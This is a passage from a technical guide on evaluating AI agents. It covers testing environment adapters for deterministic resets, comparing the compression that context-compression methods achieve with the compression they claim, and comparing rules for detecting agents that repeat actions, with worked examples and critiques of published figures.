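An evaluator can test an adapter without calling a model. Different task IDs should give different starting states, and the same ID should give the same state every time. The order of the tasks and the number of parallel runs shouldn't matter. In this test, `fingerprint` starts a task with a fixed seed and hashes its starting state and goal:

```
reference = { id: fingerprint(new_adapter(), id) for id in test_ids }
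stop if two IDs have the same fingerprint

for order in [forward, reversed, shuffled, each_id_twice]:
    adapter = new_adapter()
    for id in order:
        stop if fingerprint(adapter, id) != reference[id]
        take a few scripted actions

for batch_size in [1, 2, 4, 8]:
    run all test_ids with scripts of different lengths
    stop if any run started in a state other than reference[its id]
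```

The scripted actions change the environment before the next reset, so the test can detect anything left over from an earlier run. The scripts in the last part need different lengths because the shifted states were never visible in Islam's equal-length episodes.

Testing only two IDs is enough to catch an adapter that always opens the same task, but it can miss other faults. Suppose 30 IDs lead to only ten states, with three IDs for each. Two randomly chosen IDs have different states with probability 27/29, so the test misses the fault 93% of the time. With five IDs it still misses it 43% of the time:

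$$\frac{27}{29}\cdot\frac{24}{28}\cdot\frac{21}{27}\cdot\frac{18}{26} \approx 0.43$$

It is therefore better to include every test task. For 30 tasks, the code above starts the environment 300 times, which takes 50 minutes at ten seconds per start if they run one after another. For desktop environments that take minutes to start, the evaluator can drop some of the orders and batch sizes but should keep all the IDs.

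Gymnasium's checker covers a small part of this. It resets an environment twice with seed 123 and requires the same observation both times, unless the environment is marked as random. It then resets with seed 456 and requires only that the random number generator is in a different state. An adapter that sets up its generator correctly but always opens task 0 would pass, because the checker doesn't compare the observations for the two seeds. The checker also doesn't test task IDs, their order or the batch size.

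The acceptance test is also a good time to check that no task counts as solved at the start. In one RoboCasa task, objects could start on the counter where they belonged, so some episodes counted as successes from the beginning. After Chen and colleagues replaced those episodes, a model's success rate fell from 20% to 0%.

Saving the reference fingerprints lets the evaluator repeat the test after every software update. The fingerprints should include the first observation as well as the hidden state, because an update can change what the agent sees without moving any object. LIBERO doesn't specify a version of MuJoCo, its physics simulator, and different versions produce different images. Chen and colleagues found that using version 3.3.2 instead of 3.8.1 raised one model's success rate at picking up a bowl from 62% to 88%.

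## Comparing the compression a method achieves with the compression it claims

AGORA's third check tests whether the compressor removes as much of the agent's observations as it was set to remove. Even when a correct adapter gives the agent the right observations, the compressor determines how much of them the model reads.

Agents need compression because each call to the model repeats the history so far. If the instructions take 500 tokens and each step adds 200, a run of 10 steps sends 14,000 input tokens in total and a run of 30 steps sends 102,000, about seven times as many. Long histories can also exceed the model's input limit, and they make it harder for models to use the relevant information in them. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions. The sessions that needed compression accounted for 44.2% of all tokens,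 and the median compression removed 72.8% of the context.

Researchers often compare compressors at the same nominal strength, such as 4×, to see which loses the least when each removes three quarters of the input. The comparison fails if one method removes three quarters and another removes a tenth, because the agent using the second method still has nearly everything it needs.

### The realized ratio and the drift flag

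*Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues, 2026) defines the compression rate as the compressed length divided by the original length, and the compression ratio as the inverse. A prompt cut from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 has a rate of 0.25 and a ratio of 4. For a whole run on a given task, the realized ratio is the number of input tokens used without compression divided by the number used with it.

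A compressor can miss its target even when it works correctly. AGORA limits each prompt to a quarter of its characters, but it keeps protected parts, such as the last two steps, even when they exceed the limit. In the example above, a compressor that kept only the instructions and the last two steps would reach a ratio of 1.7 in the 10-step run and 3.9 in the 30-step run. The same setting can also compress some workloads more than others. For this reason, *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) calculates compute use from measured ratios, although it names its settings CR2, CR4 and CR8 after their target ratios.

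Zhang and Sun flag every cell whose realized ratio is less than half or more than twice the 4× target, so the band runs from 2 to 8. Their paper prints the ratios of five methods in nine cells each but doesn't mark the ones outside the band, so a reader has to count them:

| Method | Lowest and highest ratio | Cells below 2 | Cells above 8 | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | 1.0–11.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
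| ObsMask | 1.3–4.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 9 |
| HiAgent | 2.4–8.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 9 |
| AgentDiet | 2.6–7.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |
| ACON | 3.0–14.0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 9 |

ObsMask hides old observations according to their position, while the other three competitors use a language model to shorten the history. The target applies only to "budgeted methods", and ObsMask's three flags are debatable because a rule based on position has no obvious budget. AGORA has an explicit keep ratio of 0.25, so its seven flags are not debatable.

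Two methods can both pass and still be hard to compare. In the WebShop cell with qwen3.5-flash, ObsMask reached a compression ratio of 2.7 and AgentDiet reached 7.7. Both ratios are inside the band, but ObsMask kept about 37% of the input and AgentDiet kept about 13%.

### Adaptive compression or a failure to compress

On ALFWorld with qwen3.5-flash, AGORA scored 0.767, the same as without compression, but its realized compression ratio was 1.0. Because it saved no tokens, its 100% retention is little evidence of how well it preserves performance when it compresses. Zhang and Sun attribute the ratio to the short episodes, in which the protected parts already cover most of the context. They describe AGORA's whole range of ratios, from 1.0 to 11.5, as adaptive compression.

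The AGORA paper interprets a similar result differently for LongLLMLingua, a method that deletes individual tokens. Its compression ratios ran from 0.9 to 1.6, and the paper concludes that the method "fails to compress" and that its good scores come from an essentially uncompressed input. The paper also discounts the scores of Truncate-2048, which cuts off old text, because it reached only about 1.5×. Three of AGORA's own cells have ratios of 1.0 to 1.4, and two more have 1.7 and 1.8.

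AGORA compressed strongly in some cells, while LongLLMLingua did so in none. But the paper's main claim, that AGORA keeps at least 75% of the uncompressed score in eight of nine cells, depends on five cells in which AGORA hardly compressed, with compression ratios of 1.8 or less. The other three of the eight are the WebShop cells, with ratios of 3.3, 4.4 and 8.9. In the ninth cell, AGORA kept only 73% of the score, at a ratio of 11.5.

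The short-episode explanation is also incomplete. Floor-K2 is AGORA without its scorer, so it keeps only the protected parts. Its compression ratio was at least 1.9 in every cell, so the protected parts alone can't explain AGORA's ratio of 1.0. AGORA also keeps every step that the scorer rates above 0.9, even if it doesn't fit the limit, so it may have kept most of the history. AGORA's runs may also have been longer, which would lower the ratio too.

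Zhang and Sun say that AGORA beats Floor-K2 "at matched compression", with an average score of 0.387 against 0.356. But Floor-K2 compressed more than AGORA in all three ALFWorld cells, which supply most of AGORA's advantage. On WebShop, where AGORA compressed by at least 3.3×, Floor-K2 scored higher with all three models.

#### Two baselines in one table

The percentages in the results table also must come from two different baselines. In the ALFWorld cell with qwen3.5-flash, AGORA scored 0.767 and LongLLMLingua 0.467, yet the table lists both as retaining 100% of the uncompressed score. The percentages for AGORA, Truncate-2048 and Floor-K2 fit the printed baseline of 0.767, while those for the other methods fit a baseline of about 0.467. Measured against 0.767, LongLLMLingua retained 61%.

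If AGORA's and ACON's compression ratios also come from different sets of uncompressed runs, their numerators differ. An evaluator can prevent this by storing the baseline run's ID beside every ratio and checking that all methods refer to the same run.

### Averaging the ratios

A cell has 30 tasks, and there is more than one way to turn them into a single ratio. If task *i* uses *Bᵢ* input tokens without compression and *Mᵢ* with the method, the two most common formulas are

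$$\text{mean of ratios}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{B_i}{M_i}\qquad\qquad \text{ratio of totals}=\frac{\sum_i B_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

Zhang and Sun use the mean of the per-task ratios. Suppose three tasks each take 60,000 tokens without compression, and take 30,000, 30,000 and 2,000 with it. The ratios are 2, 2 and 30, and their mean is 11.3. The totals are 180,000 and 62,000, a ratio of 2.9. The mean puts the method above AGORA's band, while the ratio of the totals puts it well inside.

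The mean of ratios also depends on which run is the numerator. Averaging the share of tokens kept (0.5, 0.5 and 0.033) gives 0.344, or a ratio of 2.9 again, not 11.3. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a critique of evaluations in systems security, rejects the arithmetic mean for this reason and recommends the geometric mean, which here gives a ratio of 4.9 whichever run is the numerator.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring how much time AI tools save, recommends the ratio of means, which for paired tasks equals the ratio of totals. In one of its examples, a tool slows down typical tasks but speeds up the long ones, so the mean of ratios shows tasks taking 20.9% longer with the tool even though the total time falls by 10.4%.

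Zhang and Sun count every task equally because, they argue, a few long tasks dominate the totals and would hide how compression varies between cells. Equal counting is also meant to tell an operator how much the method compressed in "a typical episode". That is worth knowing, but the figure to use is the median, which is 2 in the example. An average that one short run can raise from 2 to 11.3 doesn't describe a typical episode. For cost, the ratio of totals is the better figure because the provider bills for the total. An evaluator can publish both the median and the ratio of totals.

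Intervals would also show when a mean depends on one run. Satish and colleagues compute the ratio of average token counts and resample tasks to get 95% intervals. Resampling the three tasks above can give a mean of ratios anywhere from 2 to 30.

The target and the result should also use the same formula. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of shortened reasoning texts, defines its target by totals but measures the achieved compression as the average share kept per text. Suppose a method cuts two texts of 900 and 100 tokens to 410 and 90. It keeps 500 of 1,000 tokens in total, which meets a target of 0.5 exactly, but the average share kept per text is 0.68. A drift check would report a gap caused only by the change of formula.

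### How the length of a run affects the ratio

The number of tokens in a run depends on how long each prompt is and how many calls the agent makes. A compressor directly controls prompt length, but it can also change the number of calls, because an agent with less information behaves differently.

A run that ends early inflates the compression ratio. In the example with 200 tokens per step, a 30-step run without compression sends 102,000 tokens. If the agent gives up after 15 steps, it sends 28,500. The ratio is then 3.6, close to the 4× target, even if the compressor never removed a token. On WebShop, an agent that forgets half of the request and quickly buys the wrong product would also show a high ratio.

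Longer runs have the opposite effect. If the compressor halves every prompt but the agent needs 30 steps instead of 15, the method sends 51,000 tokens, compared with 28,500 without compression, a ratio of 0.56. An agent may take more steps because it has to look up deleted information again or because it has started to loop.

*CoACT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a case like this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens, shortened each new observation before it entered the history. The average run grew from 92.6 to 195.0 steps, and total tokens per issue rose from 3.8 million to 10.3 million. The realized ratio was therefore about 0.37. The share of issues solved fell from 57% to 50%.

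Other studies find longer runs too. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that the method that used the fewest tokens needed substantially more steps on medium and hard tasks. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), smaller compression windows led to more steps than the full context did.

A longer run isn't always a bad sign. *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tokens per step and steps per run separately. With the small model Qwen3-8B, tokens per step were almost unchanged (9,579 without the method and 9,583 with it), while the average run grew from 44.3 to 68.5 steps. Dividing tokens without the method by tokens with it gives a ratio of 1.00 per step and about 0.65 for the whole run. Accuracy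 still rose from 1.4% to 3.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that small models often fail early and that the method kept them working longer.

#### Separating compression from run length

An evaluator can separate the two effects with one more count. Let *B* be the tokens of the uncompressed run and *M* the tokens of the compressed run. Let *F* be the tokens that the compressed run would have sent if every call had included its full history. The harness can calculate *F* from the stored trajectory without calling the agent's model again. Then

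$$\frac{B}{M}=\frac{F}{M}\times\frac{B}{F}$$

The first factor, the ratio at matched steps, compares full and compressed prompts at the same points of the same run. The second shows the effect of a different run. The factors are 1 and 3.6 for the agent that gave up halfway, and 2 and 0.28 for the agent that took twice as many steps.

Tokens per step are a weaker measure of achieved compression, because prompts grow during a run. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, average tokens per step rose from about 41,000 to 53,000 even though the method shortened every observation. The runs were more than twice as long, so their later prompts contained much more history.

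Satish and colleagues instead restrict the comparison. They leave out runs that reached the time limit when they compare tokens, and they compare steps only on tasks that both settings solved. This keeps failed and interrupted runs from distorting the ratio, but it can hide the extra tokens and steps used when a compressor sends agents into very long runs. Their success rates still count those failures because they include every run.

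### AGORA's highest ratio and its cost

AGORA's highest ratio, 11.5, is from ScienceWorld with gpt-5-mini. The costs in this cell don't fit such strong compression:

| Method | Realized ratio | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| AGORA | 11.5 | $0.0160 |
| ObsMask | 1.5 | $0.0146 |
| HiAgent | 3.0 | $0.0082 |
| AgentDiet | 3.2 | $0.0082 |
| ACON | 3.4 | $0.0077 |

If the ratios described total tokens from a common baseline, AGORA would have sent about an eighth as much input as ObsMask. But AGORA cost 10% more than ObsMask and almost twice as much as HiAgent, whose cost includes its compressor's calls to a language model.

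Output tokens could explain part of this. In Zhang and Sun's price list, an output token of gpt-5-mini costs eight times as much as an input token, so extra output can cancel a saving on input. The averaging may also contribute, because the cost uses mean token counts per task, while the ratio is a mean of ratios.

The number of compression calls is consistent with the second explanation. The ScienceWorld cell with gpt-4o-mini has 870 calls, exactly 29 for each of its 30 tasks. That fits runs that all lasted the full 30 steps, with no history to compress at the first step. The 11.5× cell has 841 calls, 29 fewer. One run that stopped after its first step would explain the gap, but so would several runs that ended a little early. If the other 29 tasks had a ratio of 3, the one-step run would need a ratio of 258 to bring the mean to 11.5. That is extreme, but a one-step run sends only its opening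 prompt. The 30 individual ratios would show whether this happened.

Even the ratio of totals doesn't determine the cost. Providers charge less, often about a tenth of the normal price, for the beginning of a prompt if it matches the beginning of a recent one. A compressor that rewrites old history breaks this match. Chen and colleagues found that AgentDiet reduced total tokens by 43.7% but raised the cost by 10.6%. Zhang and Sun's cost formula omits this effect because it uses the same price for every input token. Running time can also increase. On Terminal-Bench, Satish and colleagues found settings that used about a third of the tokens but took 20% to 80% longer.

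### Runs in which the compressor never acted

Many compressors wait until the history passes a threshold, so they do nothing in short runs. *MEMGYM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, compresses the history when a run reaches 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. On coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 678 of 1,041 runs reached that threshold. The compressor never acted in the other 363, so their results were the same with and without it.

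Xu and colleagues leave runs in which the compressor never acted out of their compression ratios. This is sensible for describing how strongly the compressor cuts when it acts, but it overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. Their ratio for this model is 1.47, and counting the 363 excluded runs as 1 would lower it to about 1.31.

Their results table has a single column for compression, but three formulas lie behind it:

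- For coding tasks, they divide the tokens before each compression by the tokens after it, average these ratios within a run, and then average over runs.
- For customer-service dialogues, they use only the last compression of each run.
- For web tasks, they divide the largest token count in the run by the final one, and drop runs in which this ratio is below 1.05.

Suppose a compressor cuts the context three times in one run, from 40,000 to 20,000 tokens, from 30,000 to 20,000 and from 24,000 to 20,000, and the run ends at 22,000 tokens. The three formulas give 1.57, 1.2 and 1.82. Xu and colleagues report 2.29 for dialogues and 1.45 for web tasks with the same kind of summarizing compressor, but readers can't tell from these numbers where it compressed more. The formulas, which the appendix lists, differ because the three parts of the benchmark record different data.

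A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the compression ratio should be reported with other figures. Without compression, the agent solved 12 of 20 coding tasks. A setting that waited for 200 messages before compressing also solved 12, but its ratio was 1.00, meaning no net compression, so the equal score is no evidence that its summaries preserve information. The most aggressive setting reached a ratio of 2.28 and solved 11, but 14 of its 20 runs hit the step limit, while none of the runs without compression did.

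### What to log

Besides the token counts of every model and compressor call, the harness should record how many tokens the full history would have needed at each call and how many the provider billed at the cached price. It should also record each compression with the length before and after. Four figures for each cell follow from these records:

| Figure | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio per compression event | Tokens before divided by tokens after, each time the compressor acts | Shows how strongly it cuts |
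| Ratio at matched steps | Full-history tokens divided by tokens sent, summed over all calls | Shows compression without the effect of run length |
| Ratio of totals | Baseline tokens divided by the method's tokens, summed over paired tasks | Shows the saving in input |
| Share of runs with compression | Runs with at least one event divided by all runs | Reveals an idle compressor |

These figures can differ widely even when a compressor works as designed. Suppose 30 runs would each send 50,000 tokens with their full history, or 1.5 million in total. The compressor acts in 10 of them, a third of the runs, cutting the context to a quarter each time and reducing each run's total to 20,000 tokens. The method then sends 1.2 million tokens, while separate runs without the compressor are slightly shorter and send 1.38 million. A developer could truthfully advertise 4× compression based on the ratio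 per event, but the ratio is 1.25 at matched steps and 1.15 by totals.

The drift flag works best on the ratio at matched steps, because AGORA's target applies to each prompt, not to the length of the run. For a cell below the band, the share of runs with compression helps show whether the compressor was idle or ran but compressed too little. AGORA's compressor ran at almost every step, so a call should count as a compression event only if it shortened the prompt.

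To compare two methods, an evaluator can run each at several strengths and plot the score against the realized compression ratio, as *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* does for reasoning texts. Methods with the same realized ratio can then be compared, whatever their labels. Satish and colleagues tested two methods with nearly the same ratio on SWE-bench Verified. Clearing old tool outputs used 0.57 times the tokens of the full context and solved 53.7% of the issues, against 53.0% without compression. Replacing the history with a free-form summary used 0.59 times the tokens and solved 42.0%.

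When researchers publish only the results of compression, others cannot compare the compression achieved with the compression claimed. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* analysed 590 points at which a harness had compressed an agent's history, but the public dataset it used lacked token counts, compression ratios and the text of the summaries. The study therefore could not test whether its best rule for timing compression beats a simple token threshold. It recommends that future datasets include the actions in order, the token counts and the summaries.

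## Flagging runs that repeat the same actions

Agents sometimes repeat the same actions over and over, with or without compression. Compression can cause this by removing information that the agent then looks up again. AGORA's fourth check flags a run as a loop if it has five or more identical actions in a row. This rule is easy to program, but it ignores what the environment returned and misses loops of several different actions. Other researchers use different rules, which can flag different runs.

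### The detection rules

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and leaving a note about it. If an agent issues five identical actions in a row, the harness records the signal `got_stuck` and ends the run. Zhang and Sun use the same threshold but only mark the run. Lowering the threshold to three identical tool calls would catch loops sooner but flag more harmless repeats. The rule would also have to state whether the three calls must be consecutive.

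OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, compares results as well as actions. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), it counts an agent as stuck after four consecutive steps with the same action and the same result. An agent that presses "next page" and gets a new page each time is not stuck under this rule.

Chen and colleagues themselves don't require the repeats to be consecutive. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step *t* and $o_t$ the observation it returned, and let κ remove differences in whitespace and in the order of arguments. Step *t* is a repeat if

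$$(\kappa(a_t),\,o_t)=(\kappa(a_i),\,o_i)\quad\text{for some earlier step } i$$

The two observations must match byte for byte. A run with at least one repeat counts as looping, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare the state before each action instead of the result after it. They start counting repeats the third time an agent takes the same action in the same observed state. The state includes fields such as the agent's location and what it is carrying, but not the step number, which would make every state unique.

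*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their trajectories, looks for whole cycles. A cycle is a stretch of a run that ends in the state where it began and visits no other state twice. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. One cycle is not yet a loop, because the agent may go back to a page and continue from there in a new direction. A cycle counts as a loop if it repeats the cycle directly before it, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is then

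$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\text{sum of the lengths of all loops}}{\text{total number of actions}}$$

### One trace under every rule

Suppose an agent has to find a refund deadline in a company's files. It searches for "refund policy" and opens the top document. It then repeats both steps twice, getting the same results each time. Finally, it presses "next page" five times and reads on.

| Steps | Action | Observation |
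|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | Search for "refund policy" | The same list each time |
| 2, 4, 6 | Open the top document | The same first page each time |
| 7 to 11 | Press "next page" | Pages 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

Steps 3 to 6 brought the agent nothing new, while steps 7 to 11 were useful. The rules mark these steps:

| Rule | Steps marked |
|---|---|
| Five identical actions in a row (Zhang and Sun; Ranaldi and colleagues) | 7 to 11 |
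| Three identical actions in a row | 7 to 11 |
| Same action and observation four times in a row (OpenHands) | None |
| Same action in the same state, from the third time on (Yu and colleagues) | 6 |
| Same call and observation as any earlier step (Chen and colleagues) | 3 to 6 |

The five-in-a-row rule flags the useful paging and misses the real cycle. In a harness that ends stuck runs, it would stop this agent at page 6, even if the deadline is on page 7. The OpenHands rule leaves the paging alone, but it also misses the cycle because the agent never takes the same action twice in a row during it. (OpenHands may apply other rules too.)

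If the state is the page on the screen, Yu and colleagues' rule marks only step 6, when the agent opens the top document from the results list for the third time. The agent has also searched three times by then, but the first search began on an empty page and the other two from the open document.

#### Three values for one loop ratio

The loop ratio for this trace depends on how one reads the definition in *TIDE*. The agent goes from the list to the document and back in steps 2 and 3 and again in steps 4 and 5. It also goes from the document to the list and back in steps 3 and 4 and again in steps 5 and 6. A literal reading gives two loops of two actions each, so the ratio is 4/11, or 36%.

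This counts step 5 twice because the two loops overlap. In a long run that only alternated between the two pages, the ratio would approach 2, but a share of actions can't exceed 1. If loops aren't allowed to overlap, only steps 4 and 5 count, and the ratio is 2/11.

The paper's pseudocode gives 0 because it stores only the most recently finished cycle. It checks whether the current cycle began where the last one ended, but when an agent alternates between two pages, a new cycle finishes at every step and overwrites the one needed for this comparison. As printed, the pseudocode can therefore count only single actions that repeatedly change nothing. If the program behind the published ratios works the same way, the ratios leave out every longer loop.

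An evaluator can catch such problems by running the detector on a short trace whose correct result is known, and can publish the trace with the code.

### Loops in real runs

Real loops often look more like the search cycle than like five identical actions in a row. Chen and colleagues give an example from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. Its search for the next unvisited server returned the same cell three times because the agent had not marked the server there as visited. The agent did useful work between the first and second searches and eventually marked the server.

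In one of Yu and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the task was to put a cooled tomato in the microwave, but the agent had put one in without cooling it. It examined the closed microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed the door and examined the microwave again. Without help, the agent used all 100 of its actions. No action in this cycle is the same as the one before it, so a rule that flags identical consecutive actions misses the cycle at any threshold.

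Exact matching also misses repeats with small changes, such as the same search with one word added. Chen and colleagues tried a broader rule that also counts calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With the full history, they found these near-duplicates in 75.7% of CodeGym tasks. Tasks that contained them were less likely to fail, so a flag based on this rule would mostly mark normal exploration.

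The rule also misses repeats when the output changes in irrelevant ways. If a command prints the time, its observation differs on every call, so the rule never matches. Masking timestamps and temporary file names before the comparison solves this, as it does for duplicate trajectories.

Counting repeated actions can wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a job to finish. The agent may check the status ten times and read "still running" each time, which is reasonable behaviour but produces nine repeats. It makes sense to list such waiting commands before the evaluation and exempt them, perhaps up to a maximum number of checks.

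### How well loops predict failure

Chen and colleagues compared CodeGym runs with and without a loop for six models, all with compressed histories:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
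| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

On average, 59.5% of the looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. A loop doesn't prove that a run failed, though, because about four in ten looping runs succeeded. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than half did.

Yu and colleagues found a sharper difference with Jev, a fast model that scores the permitted actions without writing out its reasoning. On ALFWorld, 44 of its 134 runs contained repetition and 30 of those failed, while the other 90 runs all succeeded. On MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, 61 of the 64 runs with repetition failed, and all the runs without it succeeded.

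Part of this difference comes from how runs end. A successful run stops when the task is complete, whereas each of these failed runs continued to the limit of 100 actions and so had far more chances to repeat one. Chen and colleagues' looping runs were also longer than their runs without a loop, by an average of 10.5 actions with Qwen3-8B. Difficult tasks take longer and fail more often, so loops and failure would occur together to some extent even if loops did no harm.

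Chen and colleagues also found that, with the full history, an exact loop multiplied the odds of failure by 1.62. Repeating a call but getting a new result, which their rule does not count as a loop, multiplied the odds by 2.00. Both kinds of repetition may partly reflect a long and difficult run.

#### Do loops cause failures?

Experiments that block repeats give better evidence of whether loops cause failures. Yu and colleagues substituted Jev's next-best action whenever it was about to take the same action for the third time in the same state. Its success rate rose from 77.6% to 88.8% on ALFWorld and from 39% to 62% on MapReader, so loops had caused at least some of its failures.

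Blocking repeated calls barely helped Qwen3-8B. When the model repeated a call exactly, Chen and colleagues did not execute it and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. The model solved 25.3% of CodeGym tasks with the blocker and 25.1% without it. In 71.3% of tasks, it still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. For this model, loops seem to be mostly a symptom of failing to find a way to continue.

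The same group also trained models to avoid their own loops. The training cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised its success rate by only 0.8 points. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The training also made runs much shorter, so the gain can't be attributed to fewer loops alone.

Because the effect differs so much between agents, an evaluator can't use a loop flag to work out what the score would have been without the loops. It also seems unwise to end runs automatically when a detector flags a loop. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, and success fell to 21.7%. That drop is only about ten of 300 tasks and could be chance, but some looping agents recover if the harness lets them continue.

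Loops matter even when they don't change the score, because they use tokens and time. Ranaldi and colleagues told their agents in the prompt that reading the same file twice is wasteful, but when they inspected 400 failed runs by hand, they attributed 19.1% of the failures to agents that kept rereading files without acting on them.

#### Comparing loop rates between studies

Loop rates from different studies are rarely comparable. *TIDE* measures the share of actions in immediately repeated cycles, and reports at most 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of five environments. Chen and colleagues measured the share of runs with at least one repeat, and found loops in 21.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's CodeGym runs, even with the full history. Because the measures and tasks differ, these figures don't show that the newer model loops more.

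Even under a single rule, a model's loop ratio can vary widely between environments. In *TIDE*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 36.7% on WebShop and 0.3% on ALFWorld. Phi-4-reasoning had 35.7% on WebShop and 1.4% on FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Evaluators should therefore report loop ratios separately for each environment, since an average over several could mainly reflect one of them.

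### Loops under compression

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks with its full history, and again with a summarizer that replaced older steps whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. With the summarizer, the share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and the share of all actions that were repeats rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. When they lowered the threshold to 2,048 tokens, 64.7% of runs looped.

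To find out why, they reconstructed 300 histories from compressed runs, each ending just before the model chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the most recent completed tool call and its result, and one without it. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it.

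Removing the record makes an immediate repeat more likely, but it doesn't explain every loop. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, the model repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its prompt, which is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. In another 32.1% of the compressed runs, the summary had replaced every call that the model repeated. Most of the additional loops therefore repeated calls that were no longer in the prompt.

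Summaries that listed completed actions did not reliably prevent loops. Over whole runs, summaries with some record of past actions or instructions still led to loops in 50.0% to 62.7% of cases, and the highest rate came from one that kept a ledger of actions already tried. In a separate test at 150 points where the model had looped, though, a one-line note about the earlier call worked almost as well as the full record. The model repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with the note, 15.3% with the full record and 43.3% with neither.

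#### Comparing the same tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro looped more often with compression. In the 139 runs where the summarizer acted, it looped 61.9% of the time, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks without compression, a 1.9-fold increase. Comparing 61.9% with the 21.3% rate across all 300 uncompressed runs gives a 2.9-fold increase, which is too high because the summarizer acts only in longer runs, and those loop more often anyway. Over all 300 tasks, including those where the summarizer never acted, the increase was 1.6-fold.

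Not every model loops more under compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

In a comparison of compressors such as AGORA's, a compressor can cause the agent to loop. An evaluator who removes loops as agent noise might therefore hide damage done by the compressor. Each method's loop rate should appear beside the rate without compression on the same tasks.

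A cell of 30 runs gives only a rough estimate of the loop rate. At rates like Qwen3-8B's, about 9 runs would loop without compression and 17 with it. That difference is 27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so a smaller difference between two methods could easily be chance. Combining cells makes the comparison more reliable, provided every method is run on the same tasks with the same models.

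### Finding the cause of a repeat

The same repeat in a log can come from a faulty harness, a compressed history or the agent. This program marks repeats by Chen and colleagues' rule and records two facts that help to separate the causes:

```
last_seen = {}
for step in run:
    key = (canonical(step.action), mask(step.observation))
    if key in last_seen:
        step.repeat = true
        step.delivered = (step.observation == step.environment_output)
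        step.in_prompt = last_seen[key] is still in step.prompt
    last_seen[key] = step
```

The function `mask` hides timestamps and similar values. The comparison with the environment's output also has to allow for pages that the harness shortens on purpose.

#### A stale observation

If `delivered` is false, the agent received something other than what the environment produced. For example, the agent presses "next page" and the environment moves to page 3, but the adapter sends page 2 again. The agent reasonably keeps pressing the button. Its log shows the same action and observation repeating, as in a loop, but the environment's record shows pages 3, 4 and 5. The fault is in the harness, so we can learn little about the agent from this run.

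The program needs a separate record from the environment's side, like the step ledger used to test adapters. If none exists, the evaluator can replay the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and check whether the observations still repeat. The evaluator should do this once with the original adapter and once without it. If the observations repeat only with the adapter, the adapter is causing the repeats.

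It is also worth checking that the environment executed the action. A harness that can't parse a command may return the previous page without an error message, so the agent can't tell that the action never ran.

#### A lost history

If the agent received the environment's output but the earlier call is no longer in the prompt, the compressor may have caused the repeat. The evaluator should read the summary before deciding, because the summary may mention the call in different words.

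To test this explanation, the evaluator can sample the next action several times with the missing record restored to the prompt and several times without it. If the agent repeats the call much less often with the record, losing the record contributed to the loop. A single step is weak evidence, so it is better to combine results from all flagged steps of this kind. The test takes little compute compared with a full rerun because each sample is only one action.

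#### The agent's own loop

If the agent received the correct observation and its prompt still contained the earlier call, the repeat is most likely the agent's own behaviour, even if it overlooked that call in a long prompt.

Changing the temperature is not a dependable way to remove loops. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's temperature from 0 to 0.7 under compression, the share of runs that looped rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. A deterministic agent repeats its choice when given the same prompt, but the prompt normally grows with every step, so temperature 0 may not explain the loops. Changing the temperature would also make the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

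### Choosing and publishing a threshold

Chen and colleagues' study counts a run as looping after one repeat. This threshold suits research on why agents repeat themselves, but using it for warnings in a results table would flag many runs in which the agent checked something twice and moved on. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless runs but misses more real loops.

The best way to choose is to read some runs. Suppose an evaluator reads 60 runs on development tasks, decides that 20 of them contain a real loop, and then applies three rules:

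| Rule | Runs flagged | Real loops among them | Share of flags that are right | Share of real loops found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one repeat of a call and its result | 32 | 19 | 59% | 95% |
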